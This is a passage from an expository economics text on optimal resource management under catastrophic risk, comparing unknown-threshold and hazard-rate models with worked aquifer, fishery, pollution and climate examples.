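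The policy is precautionary by stock and by control, but it is still more likely than not to end in ruin. With f/F equal to 2, drawing the aquifer down from full to 0.59 has a 69 per cent chance of triggering the event, compared with 86 per cent for drawing it down to the benchmark. In the numerical solution, the town begins by pumping about 70 per cent of what it would pump without the threat. If a threat-free aquifer is worth 1, this plan is worth 0.49 and ignoring the threat is worth 0.43. Leaving the aquifer full is worth nothing, because a full aquifer has no recharge for the town to use.

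The upper edge depends on the risk per unit. If f/F is 1 instead of 2, the town goes down to 0.76, and if it is 5, the town stops at 0.32. Spreading the same beliefs over a wider range of levels can lower f/F at the current stock, which weakens the case for stopping. A higher discount rate works in the same direction as a lower risk, because the income at stake is worth less today. At a rate of three times m, the town again goes down to 0.76. As the rate approaches zero, the edge moves up to 0.38.

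The same functions can describe the river with the endangered species, where society incurs a penalty and then uses the river freely. The table compares outcomes when the farmers know the species' critical level and when they don't. Penalties are shares of the river's value at the benchmark, and distances are measured upward from the benchmark stock, so a full river is at 1.

| Penalty | Unknown threshold: farmers stay put up to | Known threshold: farmers cross it if it lies above |
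|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.41 | never |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | never |

Suppose the critical level is 0.3 above the benchmark and the penalty is 0.25. Farmers who knew the level would stop there and save the species, but farmers who don't know it plan to draw the river down to 0.12, and the species dies out on the way. Farmers stop at a known threshold because crossing it would certainly trigger the whole penalty. When the level is unknown, each small step carries only a small chance of triggering it.

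A penalty of 1 gives the same zone as the total loss of the aquifer, since both leave the user with nothing. A penalty of 3 keeps the farmers from drawing down a full river at all. A threat to the aquifer alone could not have that effect, however high the risk per unit, because the owner earns nothing from a full aquifer and so has nothing to lose by starting to pump. In this case, harm to something other than the resource, such as a species or a neighbouring town, can justify more caution than the destruction of the resource itself.

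### Where the past matters

The aquifer's final state depends on its starting point, as a shallow lake's can. But while two nearly identical lakes on either side of a Skiba point end up far apart, two nearly identical aquifers inside an equilibrium interval remain nearly identical, because the best plan for each is to stay where it is. If one town's stock is 0.6 below full and another's is 0.95 below full, each should hold its stock at that level, even though the second town gets 19 per cent more net benefit every year. To catch up, the first town would have to risk crossing the threshold, a risk the second town has already taken, perhaps unknowingly, without crossing it.

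In a lake that can recover, the starting point stops mattering if the manager is patient enough. Greater patience has the opposite effect in the aquifer example, where it widens the interval of stocks over which the starting point matters.

The lake's planner needs to know only the current amount of phosphorus, but the town needs to know both the aquifer's current stock and the lowest stock it has ever had. Suppose that two aquifers are both 0.3 below full today, but one of them fell to 0.8 during a drought fifty years ago without harm. That town can safely draw its stock down to 0.8 again and should stop there, because 0.8 is inside the interval. The other town should head for 0.59 and may lose its aquifer on the way. The towns have the same amount of water, the same preferences and, as far as anyone can tell, the same rock, so the right policies differ only because of one old measurement.

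### Two greenhouse gases and an ice sheet

A climate threshold may depend on several stocks, whereas an aquifer has only one. Nævdal (2003), in *Optimal Regulation of Natural Resources in the Presence of Irreversible Threshold Effects*, derived conditions that the best policy must satisfy when the threshold's location is known and when it is not. Nævdal (2006), in *Dynamic optimisation in the presence of threshold effects*, extended the unknown case to many stocks, where the threshold is a curve or surface of uncertain location in the space of stocks.

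He applies this to the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which may disintegrate if the combined radiative forcing of carbon dioxide and methane, the extra heat that they trap, becomes too high. The planner regulates both gases. Low stocks are the safe ones here, so the relevant record is the highest combined forcing reached so far. In this formulation, any mixture of the two gases is safe as long as its combined forcing doesn't exceed that record. A planner who has decided not to exceed it can therefore still change the mixture, whereas a town with a single aquifer has no mixture to change.

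The mixture matters because methane breaks down within a decade or so, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In Nævdal's solution, the ratio of methane to carbon dioxide temporarily rises above its long-run level. A plausible reason is that methane can fill the remaining room below the threshold while carbon dioxide is still building up, then clear quickly when the room runs out. The pattern fits a policy that treats a tonne of methane as equivalent to more and more tonnes of carbon dioxide over time. This result depends on the assumption that the ice responds only to the total of the two gases, because they would have no shared room if each had its own threshold.

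### Are past levels really safe?

The results so far assume that a level which did no harm in the past will do none in the future. This assumption fails, as it does for Cropper's polluted society, if the event also depends on chance, such as underground flows that the town can't control. The town is then not safe even if it stays at its current level. Tsur and Zemel's 2002 paper shows that, as a result, the equilibrium interval disappears and the best policy leads to isolated steady states.

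The premise can also fail when the threshold is fixed but the harm comes late. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) point out that models of this kind let the planner learn the result of each step at once, and they argue that this fits most real cases badly. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may have passed its critical temperature in the 1970s without anyone being able to tell. Suppose that a town's past pumping had a 30 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and that after a crossing the salt water takes fifty years on average to arrive, with the same chance of arriving each year. After ten years without trouble, the chance that the threshold was crossed has fallen only to 26 per cent. Under the unknown-threshold formulation, it would be zero. The same objection applies to Nævdal's ice sheet, because ice sheets respond so slowly that a few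 calm decades at a given level of forcing are weak evidence that the level is safe.

In other systems, the manager watches one quantity but a different one triggers the event. Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, modelled a delay between the physical variables and the hazard. In their climate example, as described in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), temperature changes cause environmental stress to accumulate, and the stress can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised. Holding the temperature at a level it has already reached therefore does not guarantee safety. Liski and Salanié note that learning is still immediate in this model, because the event happens as soon as stress passes its unknown tipping point. The reasoning for the aquifer therefore applies to stress. To stay within the safe range, the planner must keep stress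 from rising above its past maximum, which may require lowering the temperature. Crépin and Nævdal warn against using their approach for every environmental problem, especially where many interacting factors affect the risk.

The speed of change can matter as well as the level. *The economics of the thermohaline circulation* (2007) concerns the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which may collapse if either the temperature or its rate of change exceeds an unknown threshold. A temperature that the climate once reached slowly may be dangerous if reached again quickly. Holding the temperature constant is still safe, since the rate of change is then zero, but the planner now has to know both the highest past temperature and the fastest past warming.

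Finally, a past low shows what is safe only if the threshold stays fixed. A coastal aquifer keeps the sea out because its fresh water stands high enough to press the salt water back. If the sea level rises, the aquifer needs more fresh water to keep the sea out, so the threshold rises too. A record low from fifty years ago then shows only what was safe when the sea was lower, so the town with the old drought measurement shouldn't rely on it. Even a town that has kept its stock constant may cross the threshold without increasing its pumping.

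## A random trigger: the hazard-rate formulation and how it differs

In the hazard-rate formulation, the catastrophe can happen at any moment, and the stock affects only how likely it is. A depleted fish population, for example, may or may not collapse this year. The manager knows the hazard rate λ(S) at each stock S but not when the catastrophe will happen. The risk depends on the size of the stock, not on how fast it falls, so a town that relies on an aquifer faces the risk every year even if the water level never drops.

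### Turning a random problem into a certain one

By tracking the probability that the event has not happened yet, Reed avoided the need for a separate calculation for every date on which the town's event could occur. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, by Reed and Echavarría Heras, explains the method in general form.

Let π(t) be the probability that the aquifer is still unharmed at time t. It starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate

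dπ/dt = −λ(S)π.

At time t, the town earns its net benefit with probability π. During a short interval Δt, the event happens with probability λ(S)πΔt and leaves the town with the post-event value φ(S). The expected present value is therefore

∫ e^(−rt) π(t) [Y(g) − C(S)g + λ(S)φ(S)] dt.

This expression is deterministic. The problem now has two state variables, the stock and the survival probability, and both follow known rules, so we can solve it with standard control theory. If λ is constant, π(t) equals e^(−λt), and the town discounts the future at r + λ instead of r.

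For a town whose aquifer has survived until today, the second state, π, scales every future benefit by the same factor, so it can't change which plan is best. The best pumping rate therefore depends only on the current stock. As under an unknown threshold, at least one best plan moves the stock in only one direction.

Reed and Echavarría Heras also show that each unit of reduction in the hazard is worth the value of the living resource minus the post-event value. Cutting the hazard by one percentage point for one year is therefore worth about 1 per cent of what the event would destroy. A manager can sometimes buy such a reduction directly. *Optimal investment in the protection of a vulnerable biological resource* applies the method to forest owners who invest in fire protection, which wears out over time.

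### Why the safe interval disappears

Suppose that salt water enters the aquifer at random and that the town can drive it back at a cost ψ each time, after which the same hazard continues. Tsur and Zemel show in their 2002 paper that keeping the stock at S is then worth

W(S) − ψλ(S)/r,

because the town expects to lose ψλ(S) every year for ever. Drawing the stock down by one more unit brings the same gain L(S) as in the benchmark. But if the hazard is higher at lower stocks, it also raises the expected loss in every later year, at a total cost of ψ|λ′(S)|/r. Drawing down pays as long as L(S) is larger than this cost.

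Letting the stock rise by one unit has exactly the opposite effects, including a lower hazard. The town should therefore let the stock rise whenever L(S) is smaller than the cost. It should hold the stock constant only where the two are equal, so the steady states are isolated points rather than an interval.

The aquifer example from the previous section, where the benchmark stock is a distance of 1 below full, shows the difference. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and each intrusion costs half of what the benchmark aquifer is worth without a threat. The hazard is 1 per cent a year in a full aquifer and rises evenly to 5 per cent at the benchmark stock. The gain from one more unit of drawdown is 4(1 − q), and the cost is 0.5 × 0.04/0.04 = 0.5, so the town settles at q = 0.875 from any starting point. A town that starts at 0.95 should let its aquifer refill to 0.875. In the earlier example,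 where the threshold was unknown and crossing it would destroy the whole aquifer, the same town should stay at 0.95.

The policy is precautionary by stock and by control, since the town leaves more water in the ground and pumps 12.5 per cent less each year than at the benchmark. The precaution depends on how the hazard changes with the stock, not on how high the hazard is. If the hazard were 5 per cent at every stock level, the town should go to the benchmark stock, however large ψ was, because its expected cost from the event would be the same whatever it did.

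In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel consider a penalty that can occur only once, as when a species dies out, and that rules out any further drawdown. The effect has the same sign but is weaker. With the numbers above, the town settles at 0.975. The event will eventually happen at any stock, so the town can only postpone a single loss, whereas with repeated intrusions it can also make all the later ones rarer.

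### When the threat makes the manager hurry

If the event destroys the resource, the loss equals whatever the resource is worth when the event strikes, rather than a fixed penalty. The manager can reduce this loss by using the resource up sooner. With a constant hazard, the manager can't make the event less likely, so the only remaining motive is to reduce the loss. Tsur and Zemel prove in the 2002 paper that the aquifer's steady stock is then below the benchmark.

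The benchmark fishery makes the forces easy to compute. Suppose a collapse leaves nothing. Fishing down at once from s₀ to s and staying there is worth

p(s₀ − s) + pG(s)/(r + λ(s)),

and the best stock satisfies

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)G(s)/(r + λ(s)).

This is Reed and Echavarría Heras's rule without fishing costs. The term λ(s) raises the required return on fish left in the sea, because they may not survive to be caught. When a larger stock is safer, the last term is negative and lowers the required return.

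With r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, the rule gives a stock of 0.425, compared with 0.45 without a threat. The threat therefore reduces precaution as measured by the stock. It also reduces precaution as measured by the control at any stock between 0.425 and 0.45, where the threatened manager fishes the stock down and the benchmark manager waits. But the long-run harvest is slightly smaller under the threat, at 0.2444 compared with 0.2475, so comparing long-run harvests would wrongly suggest that the threatened manager is more cautious.

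If the hazard is instead 0.1 × (1 − s), so that it falls as the stock grows, the best stock rises to 0.51, where the hazard is 4.9 per cent. The two fisheries face almost the same yearly risk of total collapse, yet this manager should keep more fish than the benchmark and the other should keep fewer. Even a weak response of the hazard to the stock can justify keeping more fish. At a stock of 0.45 and a hazard of 5 per cent, the two extra terms cancel if another 0.1 of stock would lower the hazard by only 0.3 percentage points. A penalty on top of the lost fish strengthens the case for caution, but only if the hazard depends on the stock.

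### Clarke and Reed on pollution

Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied the same conflict for a whole society. In the version that Reed and Echavarría Heras describe, people enjoy consumption but dislike the pollution it creates. Pollution decays naturally, but the environment may collapse irreversibly, with a hazard rate that never falls as pollution rises. A collapse leaves society with a fixed low level of utility.

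The risk of collapse makes the future count for less, which favours consuming more now. A cleaner environment may postpone the collapse, which favours consuming less. Reed and Echavarría Heras report two results from a 1990 paper by Reed and Clarke:

- If the hazard does not depend on pollution, optimal consumption and pollution are higher than they would be without the risk, and the charge that polluters should pay is lower.
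- If the hazard rises with pollution and life after a collapse is bad enough, consumption and pollution are lower and the charge is higher.

If the hazard rises with pollution but the collapse is mild, the risk of collapse can raise or lower optimal pollution, depending on the exact functions. People who agree on the science of the hazard can therefore still disagree about whether to pollute less, because they may differ on how bad life after the collapse would be.

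Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, give an example in which pollution does no harm except by making a collapse more likely. The hazard rises by one percentage point a year for each unit of pollution, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and a collapse permanently cuts income to 5 per cent of its former level. Without the threat, society would consume its whole income, and pollution would reach 20 units. With the threat, and no further penalty, their steady-state condition gives a pollution level of about 9.4, with society consuming 46 per cent of its income and spending the rest on reducing emissions. The hazard at that level is still 9.4 per cent a year, so the average wait for the collapse is about eleven years, compared with five at a pollution level of 20.

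Results of this kind also depend on what a utility of zero means, because some models, including Cropper's, represent a catastrophe as a fall in utility to zero. Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1998), in *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe*, point out that if utility is the logarithm of consumption, it is negative whenever consumption is below one unit. The planner would then welcome the catastrophe, because zero would be an improvement. One version of Clarke and Reed's model avoids this by setting utility after the collapse far below anything people experience before it.

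### Fifty years without an incident

Suppose an aquifer has stood at the same level for fifty years and no salt water has entered. If salt water enters as soon as the level falls below a fixed threshold, the town that uses the aquifer can keep it at its current level without risk of intrusion.

If the event has a known hazard of 2 per cent a year at this level, fifty quiet years had a 37 per cent chance of occurring, and the risk next year is still 2 per cent. But a town is unlikely to know its hazard so exactly. Suppose it initially thought the hazard was equally likely to be 0.5 or 5 per cent a year. The probability of fifty quiet years is 78 per cent at the lower hazard and 8 per cent at the higher. The town should now put the chance of the higher hazard at about 10 per cent, which lowers its estimate of the yearly risk from 2.75 to 0.93 per cent. More quiet years would bring the estimate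 closer to 0.5 per cent but never below it.

| | Fixed threshold at an unknown level | Known hazard | Uncertain hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk next year at the same level | none | 2% | about 0.9% |
| Risk from lowering the stock | once, while the stock falls | every year at the lower level, if the hazard is higher there | the same, but of uncertain size |
| Does letting the stock rise reduce the risk? | no, it is already zero | yes, if the hazard falls with the stock | probably, if the town believes that the hazard falls with the stock |
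| Does the past matter? | yes, the lowest stock so far | no | yes, as evidence about the hazard |

Learning that the hazard is lower than expected can justify either lighter or heavier use. In a fishery that faces total collapse at a constant hazard, a lower estimate of the hazard gives the manager less reason to harvest quickly, so the best stock rises. In the aquifer with repeated intrusions, a lower estimate of how steeply the hazard rises lets the town draw the water down further. Models in this literature often leave out such learning. Tsur and Zemel set it aside in their work on biodiversity, and Gjerde and colleagues assume that the planner never revises the probabilities.

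### Which systems fit which formulation

The unknown-threshold formulation fits mineral deposits of unknown size, and coastal aquifers if the geology alone determines when salt water enters. The hazard-rate formulation suits forest fires, disease outbreaks, severe hurricanes and the possible nationalisation of a mine, which all depend partly on events outside the manager's control. Reed and Echavarría Heras apply it to stocks of schooling fish that have collapsed suddenly, such as the Peruvian anchoveta and the North Sea herring, on the assumption that a collapse is more likely when the stock is small.

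Sometimes the manager can't influence the hazard at all. De Frutos Cachorro, Erdlenbruch and Tidball (2014), in *Optimal adaptation strategies to face shocks on groundwater resources*, study the Western La Mancha aquifer in Spain, where recharge averages 360 million cubic metres a year and fell by about 100 million after 1999. Their planner expects such a drop at an unknown date. The hazard is constant because pumping doesn't affect rainfall. Compared with a planner who faces the same average wait but knows the date in advance, this planner takes less precaution in the short run and more in the long run.

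Economists have used both formulations to study climate change. Gjerde and colleagues prefer a hazard that rises with temperature, because they think a catastrophe depends on many interacting causes and long delays rather than on average temperature alone. In their simulations, the possibility of a catastrophe is a major argument for cutting emissions even if gradual warming does no harm. Reed and Echavarría Heras justify a hazard that depends on pollution as a simple way to model thresholds that are largely unknown. This simplification is a problem if the threshold really is fixed and the harm immediate, because the planner then keeps acting to avoid a danger that past experience has ruled out, but it is more defensible when the harm comes late.

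Many real systems combine a fixed threshold with random disturbances. Suppose that salt water enters an aquifer if the stock ever falls below 40, and that each year drought temporarily pushes the stock below its usual level by a random amount, exponentially distributed with a mean of 5. A town that keeps its usual stock at 50 then has a 13.5 per cent chance of an intrusion each year, and one that keeps it at 60 has a 1.8 per cent chance. Although the threshold is known, the town faces a random hazard that decreases as its usual stock increases.

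If the town doesn't know the threshold either, it faces both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose it keeps its usual stock at 60 and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 40 or 50. Fifty years without a crossing all but rule out 50, because the chance of such a run with a threshold there is less than one in a thousand. But the town still faces a risk of 1.8 per cent a year from a threshold at 40. De Frutos Cachorro and colleagues note that in two models that combine several sources of uncertainty, one of them by Brozović and Schlenker, more uncertainty can increase precaution over one range and reduce it over another.

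### Two meanings of "endogenous"

Economists use "endogenous" and "exogenous" for these events in two conflicting ways. Tsur and Zemel call an event endogenous if only the manager's decisions can bring it about, and exogenous if chance also plays a part, even when the hazard depends on the stock. Polasky and colleagues, who work with hazard rates, call a hazard endogenous if it depends on the stock and exogenous if it is constant. A hazard that falls as the fish population grows is therefore exogenous for Tsur and Zemel and endogenous for Polasky and colleagues. In 1998, Gjerde and colleagues described their own temperature-dependent probabilities as endogenous and noted in a footnote that Tsur and Zemel call the same kind of uncertainty in Clarke and Reed's model exogenous.

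Confusing the two vocabularies can reverse a conclusion. Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty*, state that endogenous events always lead to more conservation. A reader who took "endogenous" in Polasky and colleagues' sense would wrongly conclude that a stock-dependent hazard always does so too. If collapse destroys the fishery and the hazard falls only slightly as the stock grows, the best stock is below the benchmark. Tsur and Zemel also state that exogenous events are certain to lead to more conservation only if they are reversible. By "reversible" they mean that the manager can repair the damage at a cost, and even then a fixed repair cost justifies extra conservation only if the hazard falls as the stock grows.

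## Catastrophes that destroy the stock and catastrophes that degrade the system

The fishery in the previous section was worth nothing after its collapse, but many systems keep some value after a catastrophe. A lake that has turned turbid, for example, still holds some fish. In 2011 Polasky and colleagues modeled both total collapse and this kind of degradation, each with a constant and a stock-dependent hazard. Economists had mostly studied total collapse with a stock-dependent hazard, where the threat can justify either more or less caution. In the other three combinations, the effect on caution is definite.

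### The steady stock before the shift

Let the fish grow by G₁(s) a year before the shift and by a smaller amount, G₂(s), afterwards. The post-event value is V₂(s). Suppose the manager fishes the stock down to s at once and holds it there until the event. Let V₁(s) be what the fishery is then worth. The interest on that sum equals the yearly revenue minus the expected yearly loss:

rV₁(s) = pG₁(s) − λ(s)[V₁(s) − V₂(s)].

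The fish caught on the way down sell for p each, so the manager should stop at the stock where one more fish in the sea also adds p to the fishery's value, V₁′(s) = p. Differentiating the equation and putting in this condition gives

G₁′(s) = r + λ(s)[1 − V₂′(s)/p] + λ′(s)[V₁(s) − V₂(s)]/p.

The right side is the return the manager should require from leaving one more fish in the sea. The first term is r, as in the benchmark. The second is the expected loss on the fish itself, which is worth p if landed but only V₂′(s) if the shift comes while it is still in the sea. The last is the change in the hazard from one more fish, multiplied by the loss the shift would cause.

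### The four cases in numbers

Take the benchmark fishery with G₁(s) = s(1 − s), r = 0.1 and a best stock of 0.45.

If the event destroys everything, V₂ and its slope are zero, and the rule becomes the one for total collapse in the previous section. A constant hazard of 0.05 then has the same effect as adding 5 percentage points to the discount rate, which lowers the best stock to 0.425. Polasky and colleagues compare this to a person with a higher risk of dying, who has reason to discount the future more.

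Now let the event slow the fish's growth to G₂(s) = s(1 − s/0.75), as in the first section's example of a regime shift, where the best stock afterwards is 0.3375 and the harvest 0.1856 a year. For any higher stock,

V₂(s) = p(s − 0.3375) + 1.856p,

so V₂′(s) is exactly p. If the shift comes when the stock is 0.45, the manager sells the surplus of 0.1125 immediately, at the usual price. An extra fish in the sea on that day would have sold for p too, so leaving it there cost nothing. The shift costs the owner 0.34p, but the loss is the same whether the stock was 0.45 or 0.55. With a constant hazard, the manager can't make the shift less likely or less costly, and the best stock remains 0.45. Keeping more fish beforehand would only sacrifice profit.

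When the hazard depends on the stock, a larger fish stock makes the shift less likely. If the shift only slows growth, this effect is the only term added to the benchmark rule. The shift is always a loss, because a manager with faster-growing fish could follow any plan made for slower-growing fish and have some left over. The required return is therefore below r, and the best stock is above the benchmark. If the shift destroys the stock, the rule also includes the risk of losing the fish, which favors a smaller stock, and either effect can be larger.

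| Hazard per year | Best stock if the event is total collapse | Best stock if the event slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| 0.05 + 0.01(1 − s)² | 0.432 | 0.452 |
| 0.2(1 − s)² | 0.583 | 0.483 |

At a stock of 0.45, the hazards in the last two rows are similar, at 5.3 and 6.1 per cent, but as the stock grows the last one falls twenty times as steeply. Under total collapse with the flatter hazard, the risk of losing the fish raises the required return by 5.3 percentage points, while the lower chance of collapse with more fish reduces it by only 1.8 points. With the steeper hazard, the same two effects are 6.1 and 34 points. Collapse then justifies far more caution than slower growth does, because the owner loses about five times as much from it.

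Polasky and colleagues add that the threat of slower growth will also reduce the harvest. This is true at a given stock, but the long-run harvest is slightly higher than the benchmark's, at 0.2497 a year compared with 0.2475.

If the event slows growth, the optimal policy is certain to be more cautious, but the gain from that caution may be tiny. For a manager who starts with a stock of 0.6 and faces the steep hazard, stopping the drawdown at 0.483 instead of 0.45 raises the fishery's expected value by 0.3 per cent. If the event is total collapse, stopping at 0.583 raises it by almost 8 per cent. Polasky and colleagues argue that the slower-growth case gives the precautionary principle a rigorous justification, and they extend the argument to greenhouse gas emissions. How much extra restraint it justifies depends on how steep the hazard is and how far growth would fall.

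Each hazard in the table leads to one best stock. Polasky and colleagues could not rule out other hazards for which the rule has several solutions. The best policy would then depend on the starting stock, with a Skiba point between the solutions.

### When the manager cares about a steady income

The finding that a constant hazard of slower growth does not change optimal management depends on a payoff that is linear in the harvest. Under this assumption, the owner can sell a year's surplus in a day without lowering the price, and a sudden catch is as good as a steady one. A village that lives on its fish would rather spread the catch out, so the finding may not apply to it.

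Suppose the marginal utility of harvest falls as the harvest h grows, in proportion to h^(−η). A larger η means the village dislikes uneven harvests more, and η = 0 is the linear case. The value of a fish left in the sea after the shift is then the marginal utility of the harvest the village chooses at that moment. If the harvest drops when the shift comes, fish are worth more after the shift than before, and the village should keep more in reserve. If the harvest jumps because the village is running down a stock that is no longer worth maintaining, it should keep fewer in reserve.

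Working this out for the benchmark fishery, with a constant hazard of 0.05, gives the following results.

| η | Harvest just before the shift | Harvest just after | Best stock before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | sells the surplus at once | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 0.4475 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.248 | 0.231 | 0.458 |

When η is 2, the best harvest is 55 per cent of the stock per year under both growth functions, so the shift doesn't change the value of a fish and the threat has no effect. The threat makes the village harvest more when η is below 2 and less when it is above 2. These effects are small, but they show that the incentives to harvest more and to harvest less cancel out only for particular payoffs.

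Ren and Polasky (2014), in *The optimal management of renewable resources*, derived a condition that determines whether management should be precautionary or aggressive, and found in simulations that aggressive management can be best for reasonable parameter values. *Managing renewable resources facing the risk of regime shifts*, a discussion paper from the Beijer Institute, attributes the uncertain direction of the response to consumption smoothing, and adds that a hazard that falls as the stock grows always pushes towards precaution. Arvaniti (2018), without special assumptions about the form of utility, also did not find that users should harvest less because of possible regime shifts. A manager who doesn't know how strongly the community dislikes uneven harvests therefore can't tell from the threat alone whether to harvest more or less, unless the hazard responds strongly to the stock.

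Market power matters for the same reason. A monopolist facing demand with a constant price elasticity sells only where that elasticity is above one, so η for its marginal revenue is below 1. In the benchmark fishery, it therefore extracts more when it expects an adverse shift. Deopa and Rinaldo (2020), in *Quickest Detection of Ecological Regimes for Natural Resource Management*, found the same in a model where the stock fluctuates randomly. In their model, a competitive industry extracts even more than the monopolist, while a government may extract less if society is averse enough to risk. With linear demand, the monopolist may extract more or less.

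### When pollution becomes more harmful

Some shifts leave the stock's dynamics unchanged but make each unit of it more harmful. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, modelled a society that gains βE − E²/2 a year from emissions E. Pollution P decays at the rate α and does harm of γP²/2 a year. At a random moment γ jumps permanently from γ₁ to a larger γ₂. Without a threat, the best long-run level of pollution is

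P = β(r + α)/[γ + α(r + α)].

With β = 3, α = r = 0.1 and γ rising from 0.04 to 0.10, the steady-state pollution level is 10 when γ is low and 5 when it is high. If the jump in γ has a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, the steady-state condition gives a level of 9 before the jump. Society can't make the jump less likely by emitting less, but pollution emitted today may still be there when the jump comes, and will then do more harm. So a constant hazard justifies precaution here, although it has no effect in the linear fishery.

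If the hazard is one percentage point a year for each unit of pollution, the best level before the jump falls to about 7.6. De Zeeuw and Zemel also show that it can be lower than the best level after the jump, which is 5 in this case, if the hazard rises steeply enough with pollution. This is because lower emissions before the jump both reduce the harm and make the jump less likely. With a 5 per cent hazard at a pollution level of 5, the hazard would have to rise very steeply at that level, by more than 6 percentage points for each further unit of pollution.

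Replacing the jump in damage with a doomsday event that ends all economic activity and leaves a value of zero raises the best level of pollution from 10 to 11.5, with the same constant hazard of 5 per cent. But if the harm after the jump grows without limit, the best level falls towards zero. The two kinds of catastrophe give the polluter opposite incentives. Extreme damage makes every unit of leftover pollution very harmful, while doomsday ends the harm from pollution along with everything else, so a dirtier society has less to lose. In this example, a society that stays at a pollution level above 12 has negative welfare every year and would be better off if doomsday came. De Zeeuw and Zemel therefore advise care in using doomsday models to design policy, especially when modellers set the post-event value to zero only to simplify the calculation.

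The same model shows that deliberately triggering a shift can be worthwhile when its threshold is known. In the example, society should cross any threshold below about 2.75, because emitting so little forever would be worse than the extra harm from the shift. By contrast, the town that depends on its aquifer never gains from crossing a known threshold, because the intrusion brings only losses. Whether society crosses the threshold or stops before it, it should emit less from the beginning than it would if there were no threshold.

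Society can also prepare for the damage. De Zeeuw and Zemel's example is a low-lying country that strengthens its dikes. In the model, doing this before the jump lowers γ₂. The benefit of this protection grows with the level of pollution, so society should buy it at once if it is cheap, wait until pollution reaches a certain level if its cost is moderate, and never buy it if it is expensive. If society plans to buy it later, it should emit more now, so preparing for a catastrophe partly replaces preventing it.

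### Saving for the shift

For a whole economy, the stock to hold in reserve may be capital. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015), *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, people invest in machines and buildings and burn fossil fuel, and at an unknown date a climate shift permanently reduces productivity. Before the shift, consumption grows at a rate proportional to

marginal return on capital − r + θ, with θ = λ[V₂′(K)/U′(C) − 1].

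Here V₂′(K) is the value of one more unit of capital after the shift, and U′(C) is the marginal utility of consumption before it. θ is the same term as the expected loss on a fish, with the opposite sign. Because people are poorer after the shift, capital is worth more to them, and θ is positive. If the hazard is 2 per cent a year, the shift would cut consumption by 10 per cent, and marginal utility is 1/C², then θ is 0.02 × (1/0.9² − 1), or about 0.5 percentage points. In the long run the economy should keep investing until the return on capital is half a point below r, so its capital stock should be larger than in the benchmark. If the catastrophe destroyed all value, θ would be −λ, and people should save less.

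If the hazard is constant and gradual warming does no harm, the optimal carbon price is zero and the only response needed is precautionary capital. A carbon price becomes worthwhile if the hazard rises with the stock of carbon. The two responses can then conflict, because the prospect of being poorer after the shift is a reason to build up capital, while the carbon price makes production more expensive and reduces the capital stock. In the model's extension with gradual harm, part of the carbon price reflects the welfare gain from having less carbon in the air after the shift, which is the mechanism behind de Zeeuw and Zemel's result.

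The precautionary return can also be negative when some value survives the catastrophe. In the journal version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018) allow for a lag between the tipping and its effect on the economy, and people save less before the tipping point if the average lag is long enough. A plausible reason is that people who know their capital will soon be less productive consume some of it while it still earns a high return, as the village with η = 1 does with its surplus fish.

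### Partial collapses, closures and recoveries

Polasky and colleagues expect a partial collapse to give results between those of their four cases. Suppose a disease with a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year strikes once and kills half the fish but leaves their growth function unchanged. Each fish then has an even chance of surviving, and survivors are worth more than p because the manager has to close the fishery for about a year to let the stock recover. The best stock before the disease is 0.441, which is between 0.425 and 0.45, as expected.

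A partial loss has a different effect if it removes a fixed number of fish. If a poaching fleet takes 0.2 whatever the size of the stock, for example, the best stock rises to 0.455. An extra fish left in the sea is certain to be there afterwards, and it is worth more then because the stock is low. Two events that remove about the same number of fish with the same constant probability can therefore justify opposite responses.

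A fish stock can have a post-event value of zero even if the fish survive. Nkuiya and Diekert (2023), in *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management*, model an event that closes a fishery for good, such as a moratorium or an oil spill that ruins the market for its fish. The fishing company should fish harder if the risk of closure doesn't depend on the harvest, and hold back if the risk rises strongly enough with the harvest. The fish may be thriving when a moratorium comes into force, and whoever looks after the sea next will value them, but they are worth nothing to the company. Much of the incentive to fish harder in this case comes from who owns the fish and how long they expect to keep them. Nkuiya and Diekert also find that when the company plans for a limited number of seasons and its harvest affects the risk, the best stock to leave in the sea changes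 from season to season. This makes sense because the value that a closure would destroy shrinks as the last season approaches.

Some systems can recover. Polasky and colleagues report that Peterson, Carpenter and Brock studied a lake that can switch both ways and found that the best management typically leads to repeated collapse and recovery. In the benchmark fishery, if there is a 5 per cent chance each year after a shift to slower growth that the old growth function returns permanently, the best stock after the shift rises from 0.3375 to about 0.3385, because an extra fish would be worth more than p if the old growth returned. Before the shift, with a constant hazard, the best stock is still 0.45. The manager can't influence this kind of recovery, a limitation that *Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) also notes in Reed's 1988 model. The paper raises the question of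 whether a well-chosen harvest policy could bring about a recovery, and whether the later gains would justify the smaller catches in the meantime. In a hysteretic lake that the planner can clean up, the later gains sometimes justify the earlier sacrifice.

The four cases assume that the manager notices the shift immediately. If the fishery shifts to slower growth at a stock of 0.45 and the manager doesn't notice and keeps taking 0.2475 a year, the fish will be gone in about five years, because the stock now grows by at most 0.1875 a year. In *Optimal management with reversible regime shifts*, Baggio and Fackler (2016) computed harvest policies for a fishery that switches randomly between regimes, both when the manager can see the current regime and when the manager can't. Nkuiya and Diekert report mixed evidence on the value of such information. In a numerical study, Baggio found that a fishery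 earned twice as much when its manager knew about the risk of a shift, while Kvamsdal found that managers who can see the regime respond much like those who can't.

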